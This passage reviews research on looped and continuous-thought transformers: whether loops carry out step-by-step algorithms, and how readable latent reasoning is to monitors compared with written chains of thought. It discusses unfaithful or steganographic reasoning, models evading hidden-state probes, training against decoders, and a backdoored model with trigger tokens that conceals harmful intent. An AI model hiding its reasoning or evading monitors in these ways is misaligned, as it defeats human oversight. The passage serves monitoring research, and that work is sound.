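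Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Recurrence Become an Algorithm?*, give an example of ordinary training failing to find an algorithm that the architecture can express. They trained looped transformers to combine the 120 possible shuffles of five objects. Under the usual schedule, which gradually lengthens the sequences, no model learned the task. When training first spent longer on combining just two shuffles, all ten models learned it.

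### Gradient descent in a loop

The clearest proof is for linear regression. The prompt contains examples $(x_i, y_i)$, where each $y_i$ is a weighted sum of the numbers in $x_i$. The model has to predict the value for a new input $x_q$, but the prompt doesn't include the weights.

In *Looped Transformers Are Better at Learning Learning Algorithms*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2023) trained a single GPT-2 layer to do this by looping, adding the prompt back in at every loop. It matched a standard 12-layer transformer with about a twelfth of the parameters. The error fell over successive loops and then levelled off, as it would for an iterative solver. But training scored the predictions after each of the last 15 loops, which rewards a stable answer however the model reaches it, so the error curve doesn't show which algorithm the model uses.

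Gatmiry, Saunshi and colleagues (2024), in *Can Looped Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-Step Gradient Descent for In-Context Learning?*, identify it for a simpler model. Let the columns of $X$ be the $n$ example inputs, $y$ their values and $w_t$ the estimate of the weights after $t$ steps. Preconditioned gradient descent starts from $w_0 = 0$ and repeats

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \frac{1}{n} A X \big(y - X^\top w_t\big).$$

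The bracket contains the part of $y$ that the current estimate does not explain. The preconditioner matrix $A$ adjusts the step size in each direction.

The looped model stores the prompt in a matrix $Z$, with one column for each example and one for the query. The inputs fill the upper rows, and the bottom row holds the values, with 0 for the query. Each loop applies

$$Z^{(t+1)} = Z^{(t)} - \frac{1}{n}\, P\, Z^{(t)} M \big(Z^{(t)\top} Q\, Z^{(t)}\big),$$

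where $M$ stops other positions from attending to the query, and $P$ and $Q$ contain the trained weights. With suitable weights, the bottom row after $t$ loops holds $y - X^\top w_t$ for the examples and minus the current prediction for the query. One loop is then exactly one gradient step.

The error after $t$ loops follows directly from the update. If $w^*$ denotes the true weights and $\Sigma = XX^\top/n$, then

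$$w^* - w_t = (I - A\Sigma)^t\, w^*.$$

If $A$ were the inverse of $\Sigma$, a single loop would remove the whole error. But $\Sigma$ varies between prompts, while $A$ stays fixed after training. Gatmiry and colleagues prove that the best $A$ is close to the inverse of $\Sigma^*$, the covariance of the input distribution.

The proof makes strong assumptions. Attention has no softmax, the inputs are Gaussian, and the values contain no noise. Most entries of $P$ and $Q$ are fixed, so training can adjust only $A$ and a vector $u$, which is zero in the best solution. The theorem also requires very long prompts, with about 41 million examples for two loops and five-dimensional inputs, although in experiments $A$ came close to the predicted value with fewer than five examples. The result that training converges to this solution further assumes an idealised, continuous form of training, with $u$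 held at zero and $\Sigma^*$ equal to the identity matrix.

When $u$ is zero, each loop is a gradient step for any $A$. The match between loops and steps therefore comes largely from the restrictions on the weights, and training determines how good the steps are. Gatmiry and colleagues show that training can find an effective version of the algorithm, but their proof doesn't extend to an ordinary transformer, which could solve the problem in other ways.

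### Following a path one hop at a time

Unlike regression, where answers improve gradually, permutation traversal has an exact answer at every step. In Sesodia and colleagues' version, the prompt lists the links of a 16-node cycle in shuffled order, then gives a start node and a number of hops. For example, four hops from node 3 might lead through 11, 6 and 2 to 9. They trained the model on 1 to 15 hops, reading its predictions only after the last loop and never supplying the intermediate nodes.

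The models had blocks of different sizes but the same total depth of 32 layer applications. Linear probes tested when each node on an eight-hop path became decodable.

| Layers in the block | Loops | Progress on eight-hop questions |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 | About one hop per loop in two of three training runs, finishing by loop 12 |
| 4 | 8 | About one hop per loop in all three runs, though the first hop took about two loops and a later loop covered two hops |
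| 8 | 4 | Several hops within a loop in both runs |

The third run of the 16-loop model doesn't fit the pattern. It answered 99% of the questions correctly, but hops 2 to 7 never became decodable.

The probes also showed which direction a model went around the cycle. Twelve hops forward on a 16-node cycle lead to the same node as four hops backward. In the 16-loop model, probes recovered all twelve nodes on the forward path and did much worse on the three intermediate nodes on the shorter backward path.

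An ordinary transformer with 32 separate layers never solved the task at the looped model's usual learning rate, but solved it in four of five runs at a lower rate. On four-hop questions, almost all the nodes then became decodable only from layer 25 onwards, rather than at layers spread through the network. With an extra training loss at layers 8, 16 and 24, the nodes appeared earlier and in order, but at uneven intervals. A model can therefore learn a series of steps without sharing weights between loops, but in these experiments only the looped model did so without intermediate supervision.

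To test whether the looped model uses its intermediate states, Sesodia and colleagues copied the hidden states around the answer position from a donor question into the model's processing of another question. The two questions shared a cycle but had different start nodes. In two of three runs, the model always gave the donor's answer when they copied the states after the second loop or later. In the third run, this happened only after the sixth loop.

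This shows that the copied states affect the answer, but not that the model continues from the current node. Because both questions used the same cycle, a record of the donor's start node would be enough to produce the same answer. A stricter test used a donor with the same start node but a different cycle. If the state holds the current node and the next loop looks up that node's successor in the prompt, the model should take its first hops along the donor's cycle and the rest along its own. Answers matching this mixed path exceeded chance in only one of five runs of the eight-loop model, where they reached 19%.

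The failure doesn't rule out step-by-step computation. The state might identify a node by its link's position in the donor prompt's shuffled list, and that position would hold a different link in the other prompt. Still, the evidence that nodes appear in order is much stronger than the evidence that each loop computes the next node from the last.

### Training sets the pace

Zhang and colleagues studied the pace directly, with models of at most 25 million parameters. In one task, the input is a list of shuffles of four objects, and at each position the model must give the combined effect of all the shuffles so far. Correct answers spread along the list from left to right as the model runs more loops. The table shows how many more positions the models solved with each loop.

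| Loops in training, for a list of $n$ shuffles | Positions solved per loop (median) |
|---|---|
| $2n$ | 0.51 |
| $n$ | 1.00 |
| $n/2$ | 2.00 |
| $n/4$ | 4.00 |

The models carried out about as many steps per loop as they needed to finish within the available loops. One loop therefore carries out one step if training provides one loop per step. When Zhang and colleagues took a model that solved one position per loop and trained it further with fewer loops, it came to solve two positions per loop.

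This rule has limits. On parity, the task of tracking whether the number of ones so far is odd or even, the speed never fell below about 1 to 1.5 positions per loop, however many loops training allowed. The operation is so simple that attention can combine more than one position without extra computation.

Interventions confirmed that the order of solving reflects the computation and not just the decoding. In two models, replacing the hidden state at one position damaged only later positions that the model had not yet solved. The boundary between solved and unsolved positions advanced at the measured speed. This is better causal evidence than the copying tests on permutation traversal because it shows when later results stop depending on earlier ones.

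### How the same weights can do different things

The number of steps completed per loop can also vary within a run. In *Shared Weights, Selected Computations*, Wu, Hu and Zhang (2026) trained looped models to follow eight links in a ten-node graph, scoring only the final answer. They then decoded the state after every loop using the model's own output layer.

Five of twelve models with eight loops moved one node per loop. Two others moved two nodes per loop, reached the answer early and stayed there. The other five were irregular, including one whose most common prediction jumped seven nodes in a single loop. One of the models with six loops moved two nodes in some loops and one node in others.

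A seven-step jump in the decoded output doesn't necessarily mean that the model took all seven steps at once. In Sesodia and colleagues' models, the output layer followed the path in only one run for each number of loops, but probes found intermediate nodes in most runs. The irregular models may also make progress that their output layers can't decode.

The weights are the same in every loop, so any difference between loops must come from the hidden state that enters the block. To test whether the state can select the operation, Wu and colleagues froze the block $F$ and placed a small trained linear layer $J$ in front of it:

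$$h_{t+1} = F\big(J(h_t)\big).$$

The layer $J$ changes each token's state separately, so it cannot look up links in the graph. One version of $J$ was trained to make the next loop advance one node beyond the answer, and another to make it advance two. In one model, the first version reached its target in 99.6% of cases and the second in 98.2%. Without $J$, an extra loop advanced one node 48.2% of the time. The same weights can therefore carry out either move.

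The choice depends largely on attention. An attention head outputs $\alpha V$, where the pattern $\alpha$ sets how much the head reads from each position and $V$ holds the content at those positions. Suppose one run is at node C, and its graph has the link C→D. A second run is at node A, and its graph has the links A→B and C→E. If the first run's pattern replaces the second's, the head should look up C in the second graph, which gives E. If the head's whole output is replaced instead, the answer should be D.

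Wu and colleagues found E in 77.8% of cases with the first replacement and D in 80.9% with the second. They then swapped patterns between the one-node and two-node versions of the same run. Two-node patterns raised the share of two-node answers in the one-node run from 0.1% to 65.9%, and the reverse swap raised one-node answers from 0.5% to 78.5%. The state therefore affects the computation mainly by changing which link the block looks up. Other parts of the state must also contribute, since the swap often failed.

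The mechanism also appeared in the 2.6-billion-parameter Ouro after light fine-tuning on stories in which a letter passes from person to person. When asked who held the letter after eight transfers, Ouro answered 0 of 256 questions correctly without $J$ and 251 with it. Copying only the attention patterns of 16 heads from the runs with $J$ into the runs without it gave 248 correct answers.

These experiments show which operations the state can select, but not what selects the operation in an ordinary run. $J$ was trained to produce the two moves, and the three graph models in the attention tests were chosen because they already showed both speeds. Exchanging attention patterns between a fast loop and a slow loop of an unaltered run would test the ordinary case.

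Training on intermediate answers makes the one-step pattern more rigid. Wu and colleagues trained five pairs of models from identical starting weights, scoring one model in each pair only on the final node and the other on the correct node after every loop. Using $J$, they could always make the models scored after every loop advance one node, but could make them advance two in only 13.2% of cases. For the models scored only on the final node, the rates were 66.5% for one node and 50.5% for two.

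### Sudoku without gradual progress

The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) solves puzzles such as Sudoku and produces the whole grid at once. It has two recurrent modules, and *Dynamical Systems Theory Behind a Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (2026) describes its computation as a series of high-level cycles, each made up of several low-level steps. Another loop runs outside these modules, and researchers call each of its repetitions a segment. If each segment carried out a step of a human-like method, the grid should contain fewer errors after every segment.

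*Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (Ren and Liu, 2026) found that the error on individual puzzles dropped quickly at first, stayed level for many segments, and then either fell to zero almost at once or never reached it. The error fell smoothly when averaged over many puzzles because they were solved at different times.

During the level stretch, the hidden state often stayed near a false fixed point, a state that barely changes but decodes to a wrong grid. In one puzzle, Ren and Liu started the model from many different states. It found the solution in one or two segments when it started nearer the correct fixed point, but when it started nearer the false one, it stayed there for a long time or never left. The false fixed point had fewer repeated digits in its rows, columns and boxes than the states around it, so the model would have had to pass through grids with more repeats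 to reach the solution.

Ren and Liu conclude that HRM guesses instead of reasoning. As evidence, they show that its accuracy rises when it gets more attempts at each puzzle. When they relabelled the digits in nine ways and took a majority vote, accuracy on very hard Sudokus rose from 55.0% to 73.2%. It reached 96.9% when they also added votes from ten checkpoints of the same training run and trained the model on partly solved puzzles.

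The evidence against gradual improvement is strong, but it doesn't establish that the model is "guessing". Many search algorithms also get stuck at nearly correct solutions and do better with several starting points, yet they follow a definite procedure. The hidden state could also be making progress that doesn't appear in the decoded grid. Ren and Liu examined the hidden state mostly by plotting its two main directions of variation.

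HRM's training offers a simpler explanation for the missing steps. The loss compares the grid after every segment with the complete solution, and gradients don't pass from one segment to the next, so training doesn't reward a segment for leaving a partial solution that is useful to a later one. Wu and colleagues' stepwise models also had a target after every loop, but each target was the next node on the path, and the models learned to move one node at a time.

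### Running more loops than in training

If every loop advanced one hop, a ninth loop would overshoot the answer to an eight-hop question. Wu and colleagues' stepwise models do overshoot in this way. The models trained only on the final answer stay at it, even when they run for twice their usual number of loops, so their block must respond differently once the answer is reached. Sesodia and colleagues' 16-loop models also stop advancing when they reach the answer.

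Extra loops can improve accuracy when a model had too few to finish its task, but adding too many can reduce it. Zhang and colleagues trained a model on shuffles of four objects, using about eight loops for lists of 32 shuffles. It solved 69% of positions in these lists with eight loops and 97% with 16, because the correct answers had time to reach the end of the list. With 48 loops, accuracy fell back to 78%. For a model trained on addition modulo 60, accuracy fell much further, from 75% with eight loops to 5% with 48.

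Zhang and colleagues turn this into a stopping rule. A model that solves $v$ positions per loop should run for about $n/v$ loops on a list of length $n$. The rule came close to the best accuracy possible with any fixed number of loops, but it requires a task where both $n$ and $v$ can be measured.

Gatmiry and colleagues found that regression models trained with two or five loops kept improving when run for well over that number. This follows from the error formula, in which each further loop shrinks the error as long as all the eigenvalues of $A\Sigma$ lie between 0 and 2. But Yang and colleagues' GPT-2 layer became unstable beyond its trained number of loops if that number was too small or if the prompt was fed in only once.

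HRM can fail even within its trained number of segments, because an easy puzzle needs only a few of them and later ones can undo a correct solution. On Sudokus with a single row or cell missing, it kept a correct solution only about 75% of the time. It sometimes filled the row correctly within two segments and then made it wrong again. Training on partly solved puzzles removed the problem, presumably because the model learned to leave a nearly finished grid alone.

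### Why known intermediate answers help

All of these tests depend on knowing what each step should produce. Researchers use the correct nodes on a path to label data for training probes, to predict the answer after an intervention, and to check for other routes, such as going backward round the cycle. Ordinary text rarely comes with known intermediate steps. On the question about the boot-shaped country's currency, a model might identify Italy first or connect the boot directly to the currency, and researchers can't tell which from a correct answer.

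Controlled tasks also let researchers vary the number of steps. Zhang and colleagues record the first loop after which the decoded answer $\hat{y}_i$ at position $i$ stops changing:

$$\tau(n, i) = \min\{k : \hat{y}_i^{\,t} = \hat{y}_i^{\,T} \text{ for all } t \ge k\}.$$

Here $n$ is the input length and $T$ is the last loop. If the largest $\tau$ stays constant as $n$ grows, the model is using a shortcut or refining all positions together. If it grows in proportion to $n$, the model works through the positions in order. Logarithmic growth indicates that the model combines them in parallel. Ordinary questions have no comparable measure of length, so a settling time of ten loops is hard to interpret.

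Once a state reaches a fixed point, skipping a loop changes nothing, whether the model got there in ten steps or in one. Tests on late loops can therefore miss a step-by-step algorithm that ran earlier, so Zhang and colleagues argue that tests should target the loops before the state settles.

Sesodia and colleagues suggest that the lens readings of Huginn may have missed a sequence that trained probes would find. Huginn was also trained with a random number of loops, which may have kept it from adapting its pace to a fixed number. Training probes on Huginn with a permutation traversal task would test the first explanation, but it would not show how Huginn handles ordinary questions.

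Even when a task has known steps, researchers can find only the algorithm they look for. The 16-loop run, whose middle hops they couldn't decode, may have used a different one.

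## Is latent reasoning as readable as a written chain of thought?

Latent reasoning is less readable than a written chain of thought. In what appears to be the only study to give monitors both kinds of record on the same tasks, decoded thoughts were almost as useful as written steps for school arithmetic, but most of that benefit disappeared on a new set of problems. Written reasoning has gaps too, since models often leave out things that influenced their answers. But people can read text directly, while a vector has to be decoded by a tool whose mistakes may go unnoticed.

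### Five parts of readability

*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) separates legibility (whether a reader can follow the record) from coverage (whether the record includes the reasoning behind the answer). A record with both can still be unfaithful if the model reached its answer another way. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, therefore list faithfulness as a separate condition for useful monitoring.

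Comparing text with vectors also raises the questions of whether a reader can tell when an interpretation is wrong and whether the record stays readable as training continues. The first question matters more for vectors because they have to be decoded before they can be interpreted. In the table, "no measurement" means there appears to be no published result.

| | Written chain | Continuous thoughts | Loops |
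|---|---|---|---|
| Can a person read it without tools? | Usually | No | No |
| Does it cover the steps that mattered? | Partly; models often leave out hints they used | Often for short arithmetic problems, less often for long ones | Mostly shows the next word; no measurement of how many steps it covers |
| Is it faithful? | Varies widely with the model and the test | Good evidence for simple arithmetic; answers to logic puzzles barely depend on it | Editing one concept sometimes changes the answer; no measurement for a series of steps in ordinary questions |
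| Can a reader detect a wrong reading? | Text needs no decoding; rewording it can reveal hidden content | Yes in arithmetic, by editing the question; no measurement for other tasks | Editing a decoded concept gives a partial check; no measurement of error rates |
| Does it stay readable under further training? | Reinforcement learning can make it less faithful | No measurement under reinforcement learning | Most readings of Ouro survived training on written reasoning; no measurement under reinforcement learning |

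Written reasoning can also be hard to read. Davies and Bearman describe an OpenAI report on misbehaving agents, which printed "plain-language interpretations" beside the agents' own reasoning, presumably because the original was hard to follow. They propose that developers use a language model, calibrated against human ratings, to score legibility from 0 (unintelligible) to 4 (easy to follow). This score would have no direct equivalent for a vector, because a vector's score would depend on the decoder as well as on the model.

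### Why hard tasks push reasoning into text

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) argues that an ordinary transformer has to write out its reasoning on hard enough tasks. Only the written token passes from the top layer back to the bottom, so the text serves as working memory, and any long chain of dependent steps has to pass through it at some point.

This shows that some of the reasoning must be in the text, but not that people can understand it. A model could in principle use ordinary words with private meanings. Korbak and colleagues add a second premise, that models learn from human text before they learn to reason and so tend to use words as people do. They call the combined claim the externalized reasoning property. It holds that on sufficiently difficult tasks, transformers must use the chain of thought as working memory, and that people can understand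 it by default.

Korbak and colleagues distinguish this necessity from a propensity to think out loud. A model may write down its plan for an easy task out of habit, and training could remove the habit without making the model less capable. If the task is too long to do without writing, the model can't drop the text so easily. They think many of the most serious harms, such as sabotage that requires planning ahead and avoiding detection, would need this kind of extended reasoning, but they leave open whether all would.

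Two later papers examine how much models can do without writing out their reasoning. *The Depth Ceiling* (2026) reports that current language models struggle to discover and carry out complex multi-step plans entirely in latent states, and concludes that they depend on written reasoning for deep tasks. *Think Fast* (2026) estimates how long a task frontier models can complete without a chain of thought, measured by the time it takes a human. These limits can change as models improve.

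Continuous-thought and looped models weaken the argument in different ways. Looping lets a model apply more layers before it has to write something, so it can solve harder problems without writing, but problems that are hard enough still require it. Coconut, a continuous-thought model, doesn't have to write anything before its answer, however many thoughts it uses.

### How faithful is written reasoning?

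Davies and Bearman describe three ways a written chain of thought can be unfaithful. The model may settle on an answer first and then write a justification. It may need the extra computation that writing provides, but the words don't reflect that computation. Or it may hide information in its choice or order of words (steganography).

To test whether a written chain of thought leaves out something that influenced the answer, researchers add a cue that changes the answer and check whether the reasoning mentions it. To test whether the model relies on the written steps, they alter or remove some and see whether performance falls as expected. To test for hidden content, they reword the chain without changing its apparent meaning, and a drop in performance suggests that the exact wording carried such content. Davies and Bearman found no leading developer that reports a full set of these tests.

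The best-known results come from tests that give models questions with hints to the answer. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) reports that when Chen and colleagues tested reasoning models this way in 2025, the models' written reasoning acknowledged the hints they had used in only 1–20% of cases. The same paper cites a 2026 evaluation by Young of 12 open-weight models, with 7 to 685 billion parameters, whose faithfulness ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. Training method predicted faithfulness better than model size did. The two studies tested different models and may have scored them differently, so the higher figures in 2026 don't show that models became more faithful.

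A low score on a cue test shows that the text left out one influence on the answer. The rest of the chain may still describe real steps and be useful to a monitor. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites an earlier comparison in which three reasoning models were substantially more faithful than their non-reasoning counterparts, but that comparison used only one kind of hint, an opinion stated by the user.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports more favourable results from testing whether a model's explanation of one decision helps another model predict what the first will do in related cases. Across 18 models, the explanations often described the real criteria for a decision, though with considerable room for improvement. They also improved predictions more than explanations by other models that had given the same answer, even stronger models, so they probably drew on information that only the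 original model had. But explaining a decision is a different task from reasoning towards it, so the result doesn't transfer directly to chains of thought.

Training can make written reasoning less faithful. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* reports that reinforcement learning that rewards only correct answers lowered faithfulness by 10 to 14 percentage points while accuracy held steady. Korbak and colleagues had warned of this kind of drift, and were also concerned that rewarding models for reasoning that looks good teaches them what to show. Rewarding only the final output could have a similar effect, because the same weights produce the output and the reasoning. OpenAI has since reported a substantial drop in monitorability for GPT-6 Astra, which still writes a chain of thought.

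### Giving monitors both kinds of record

Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026) compared text and continuous thoughts directly in *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* They used versions of Llama-3.2-1B that answered at once, wrote out their reasoning, or reasoned in continuous thoughts with CODI or SIM-CoT. In this study, SIM-CoT was a version of CODI with a decoder for each thought.

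The monitors had to detect whether a model had relied on a hint, such as a user saying "I think the answer is 1020". If $\hat{y}_1$ is the model's answer with the hint, $\hat{y}_0$ its answer without, and $y_{\text{hint}}$ the answer that the hint suggests, then the model relied on the hint if

$$\hat{y}_1 = y_{\text{hint}} \quad \text{and} \quad \hat{y}_1 \neq \hat{y}_0.$$

The monitor saw only the run with the hint, so it had to infer what the model would have answered without the hint. The hints were always correct, because a wrong answer that matched the hint would reveal that the model had used it. Some models rarely relied on hints, so Ferreira and colleagues first fine-tuned all the models to use them.

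The table gives each monitor's AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random case of hint use above a random case without it. Random guessing would score 0.5. Ferreira and colleagues fine-tuned a language model as a monitor for each kind of text, using GSM8k for arithmetic and ECQA for common-sense questions. They tested the monitors on new datasets, SVAMP (arithmetic) and SIQA (questions about social situations). The GSM8k and ECQA figures are calculated here from the scores on the new datasets and the reported changes.

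| What the monitor reads | GSM8k | SVAMP (new) | ECQA | SIQA (new) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written chain and answer | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Answer of the model that doesn't reason | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| CODI's answer only | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| CODI's thoughts, through the logit lens | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| SIM-CoT's answer only | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.62 |
| SIM-CoT's thoughts, through the logit lens | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.57 |
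| SIM-CoT's thoughts, through its decoder | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.63 |

On GSM8k, monitors that read thoughts decoded with the logit lens did almost as well as the monitor that read written reasoning. On SVAMP, they beat reading the answer alone by only 0.02 for CODI and 0.01 for SIM-CoT, compared with 0.08 for each on GSM8k. The monitor of written reasoning lost only 0.03 on SVAMP. The logit-lens monitors had apparently learned to interpret decoded thoughts in a way that depended on the GSM8k problems.

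Much of each score also doesn't depend on a reasoning record. A monitor reached 0.87 on the model that doesn't reason, possibly because the monitor could recognise problems that the model was unlikely to solve without a hint.

Written arithmetic was easy to monitor because when a model relied on the hint, its answer disagreed with its last written step 79% of the time, compared with 4% otherwise. Common-sense questions allow many plausible arguments, so the model could write a justification that fitted the hint. On these questions, its answer disagreed with its last written step 26% of the time when it relied on the hint and 7% otherwise. When Ferreira and colleagues created a mismatch by swapping in reasoning from another question, the monitor's score rose from 0.68 to 0.82.

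A probe on the hidden states at the answer was the most consistent monitor, scoring 0.90 or 0.91 on GSM8k for all four models. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that the task and the monitor's access to the model's internals matter more than whether the reasoning is latent. That conclusion is reasonable for detecting one known behaviour from labelled examples, but it doesn't show that latent reasoning is as readable as a written chain of thought, because the probe mostly used the answer token and gave a score without explaining the reasoning.

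Written reasoning also had the advantage that an off-the-shelf model, Qwen3-14B, could read it without special training. Qwen3-14B scored 0.88 on GSM8k, a result not shown in the table. Ferreira and colleagues did not test an off-the-shelf model on decoded thoughts. The study tested only induced hint use in a 1-billion-parameter base model, and nobody appears to have run a similar comparison on looped models.

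### Do answers follow a change in the facts?

A faithful record should describe reasoning that responds to the relevant facts. Jin, Yang and Wang (2026), in *Final Checkpoints Are Not Enough*, tested this on ProsQA by changing one link in a puzzle's graph so that the correct answer switched from $A$ to $B$. They found 405 puzzles where such an edit was possible. Their measure is counterfactual responsiveness, the share of originally correct answers that switched:

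$$\text{CFR} = \Pr\big(\hat{y}(x') = B \mid \hat{y}(x) = A\big),$$

where $x$ is the original puzzle and $x'$ the edited one. With GPT-2, the score was 0.725 for written reasoning, 0.166 for Coconut and 0.038 for CODI. A model trained to answer at once scored 0.003.

The latent models score far below the 50% expected from guessing between two options, so something in the puzzle other than the path must still point to the original answer. Edits alone did not cause the low scores, because accuracy in a control late in training was 96.8% after edits that left the correct answer unchanged and 20.9% after edits that changed it. With a written chain, answers also failed to follow the change in more than a quarter of cases. The test measures only answers, so it doesn't show whether the written steps matched them.

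Coconut became less responsive as continuous thoughts replaced the written steps. Between epochs 11 and 20, its accuracy rose from 72.8% to 90.6%, while its responsiveness fell from 69.5% to 28.3%. Delaying the switch to fully latent reasoning delayed this drop, which is good evidence that the switch causes it. Supervising each thought with the step it replaced made the model more responsive in later stages.

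The decline doesn't occur on every task. Jin and colleagues trained Coconut on the same arithmetic problems in two formats and replaced all its thoughts with noise at different points in training. As training went on, the noise changed fewer predictions when the model had to choose between two answers, but more when it had to produce the number itself. A two-option test can therefore make latent reasoning look less important than it would be in ordinary use.

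### Could a vector be harder to fake?

Some researchers see a safety advantage in latent reasoning. *Latent reasoning oracles research notes* argues that a model can easily write a misleading chain of thought because it has good control over its text. Claude, for example, will write its reasoning in capital letters if asked. A continuous thought has no readable text to manipulate, and the model may not know how a decoder would interpret it. The notes add that latent reasoning packs ideas into fewer positions, which leaves less to inspect and makes it harder to spread one idea over many tokens. Even so, they tentatively conclude that latent reasoning is worse for safety.

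Zhu and colleagues make a related argument for Ouro. They say that the model reaches its answer through its hidden states and that any text is optional. They argue that the decoded words are a "faithful snapshot" of what the model currently represents, because training scores a prediction from the state after every loop.

They also set a stricter standard, that changing an intermediate state should change the answer accordingly. They could not manipulate the latent reasoning, so they instead checked whether predictions on ambiguous questions changed from loop to loop. Such changes show that the first loop had not fixed the answer, but they don't show that the decoded words describe how the model reached it. Wang and Reid's later edits to Ouro only partly meet the stricter standard, since swapping an intermediate concept redirected only a minority of answers.

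The argument is right that a vector inside the computation isn't an explanation written for an audience. But an overseer reads the decoder's output rather than the vector, and the decoder can be wrong even if the vector is exactly what the model computed. A vector can also be part of the computation without being important to the answer, as Coconut's thoughts on ProsQA show.

The advantage could also disappear if developers train against a decoder, penalising the model whenever the decoder reports something undesirable. This training could favour vectors that the decoder misreads. Ferreira and colleagues cite research in which models evaded probes on their hidden states. Text has the same weakness, so a fair comparison needs vectors and text that nobody has trained against. In that case, the claim that vectors are harder to fake is plausible but untested.

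*Ulterior Motives* (Ramjee, 2026) comes closest to testing this. Ramjee trained a GPT-2 Coconut model on social dilemmas with two trigger tokens, T and O. During training, T came with immoral reasoning, but the model was to act immorally only if O was also present. The model learned to do this, producing moral outputs 91.7% of the time with T alone and 12.4% with both tokens.

Ramjee then trained linear probes to distinguish runs with both triggers from runs with O alone. On new runs without O, the probes detected T with 89.4% accuracy from the first thought and 58.3% from the sixth, although the outputs were almost all moral with or without T. He interprets this as the model planning something harmful and then suppressing it.

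The probes may have detected the trigger instead of the reasoning. Token T was present in one half of every comparison, and a trace of it could fade over six thoughts without any plan or suppression. Adding a third token that always came with moral reasoning would test this. The experiment still shows that a continuous-thought model can have a hidden condition for harmful behaviour while producing harmless outputs, so reasoning that isn't written as readable text isn't necessarily honest.

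### How a decoded record can mislead

Some decoder failures are obvious. On common-sense questions, SIM-CoT's decoder turned every thought into a variant of "People ...". It is more dangerous when a decoder produces a fluent, plausible solution that the model never used. In arithmetic, researchers can check a decoded step by changing the question, because they can predict how the number should change. They can't predict as precisely how a decoded intention or judgement should change.

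On arithmetic problems, Cywiński and colleagues swapped CODI's latent thoughts for others with the same intermediate results, a test comparable to rewording a written chain of thought. A similar test on other tasks would require knowing which latent thoughts mean the same thing.

Liang and Pan's results for CODI suggest that a decoded record may also be readable only because the model learned from written solutions. A model that developed its latent reasoning through rewards for correct answers might not store its steps as recognisable words. Dilgren and Wiegreffe's high decoding rates are therefore evidence about models that learned from written solutions, not about latent reasoning in general.

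A short list of top words can also leave out most of what the lens shows. The top ten words that Dilgren and Wiegreffe read for each thought typically covered at least 90% of the probability in three of their four arithmetic models, but in CODI on Llama it took the top 5,000 words to cover as much. Olszowiec and colleagues found that in Ouro and two other looped models, 73–88% of the change in word probabilities came after the top word had settled, so reading only the top word after each loop misses much of the change.

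The probabilities don't reliably indicate errors either. Olszowiec and colleagues decoded each loop of Ouro's "Thinking" models as the models predicted the next word of a prompt. The average gap between confidence and accuracy grew from 0.13–0.14 at the first loop to 0.18–0.21 at the last. The models ran for six loops, two more than in training, which may have contributed.

Korbak and colleagues warn that even a benign written chain of thought can create a false sense of safety if the harmful reasoning happens in the activations. The warning applies more strongly to latent reasoning, which does more of its computation in the activations. Finding 30 and 40 in the thoughts for Carmen's puzzle is good evidence about a calculation, but finding only harmless words would be much weaker evidence that a model isn't planning something harmful, because the tool could have missed the plan.

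### Mixtures of words keep a readable record

Some continuous thoughts are easier to read than others. In Soft Thinking and Latent-SFT, each thought is a weighted average of word embeddings. The model computes the weights first, so an overseer can record them and see exactly which words went into the thought and in what proportions. Coconut uses raw hidden states, which aren't built by averaging word embeddings, so there are no such weights to record. The logit lens can always rank words for these states, but those words may not describe them.

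A reader can know which words are in a mixture without knowing how the model uses them. QwQ-32B mostly followed the top word in a mixture, so its list of top words is close to an ordinary chain of thought. A model trained to use mixtures could learn to give particular combinations their own meanings, much as a written chain can hide a code in its wording. It would help detect this to change the mixture weights while keeping the same leading words, and check whether the answer changes.

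## Do the findings carry over to larger and deployed models?

There is little evidence either way. Only one comparison directly tests how readable continuous thoughts are at different model sizes. It covers two sizes, and its results differed for Coconut and CODI. The question became pressing in September 2026, when the technology publication *The Information* reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra uses looped layers. Outside researchers can't inspect Astra's hidden states, so the dispute over Astra is mostly about how much computation it can do between written tokens.

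### What the studied models have in common

Most of the models that researchers have decoded or edited have between 124 million and 3.5 billion parameters. A few experiments with Coconut and CODI used models with up to 8 billion, and the clearest cases of one algorithmic step per loop come from networks much smaller than GPT-2. The tasks are also narrow. School arithmetic, puzzles about invented categories, and finding paths through small graphs all have short answers, and researchers usually know the steps in advance.

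Coconut and CODI also learned their latent steps from written solutions. Huginn and Ouro learned from general text, but researchers have decoded them mostly on prompts answered with a word or a number. Deployed frontier models are far larger, work on open-ended tasks and have usually gone through extensive reinforcement learning.

### From GPT-2 to Llama

Dilgren and Wiegreffe compared the base models GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B, which is roughly ten times larger. They used forward chaining, their method for finding and checking a solution without a reference answer. The share of problems with a verified solution was up to 49 percentage points lower on Llama than on GPT-2 with Coconut, but the two models differed by at most 8 points with CODI.

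Dilgren and Wiegreffe suggest that solutions can be decoded much less often from the larger Coconut model. That model may also need its thoughts less. On arithmetic, Llama scored only about 6 points higher with Coconut than when trained to answer at once, compared with about 26 points higher with CODI. Solutions stayed readable in the CODI model, where thoughts still made a large difference, which suggests that size made Coconut's thoughts less necessary and not just harder to decode.

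Part of the drop may come from how well the model was trained. Shen and colleagues had reported 45.3% for Coconut on Llama, almost ten points higher than Dilgren and Wiegreffe's version. GPT-2 and Llama also differ in vocabulary and pretraining data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size. Even the larger model is much smaller than typical deployed models.

### Latent reasoning learned in pretraining

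The high decoding rates may not apply to models that learn latent reasoning during pretraining. Dilgren and Wiegreffe warn that the logit lens may fail on these models because they may be less closely tied to natural language.

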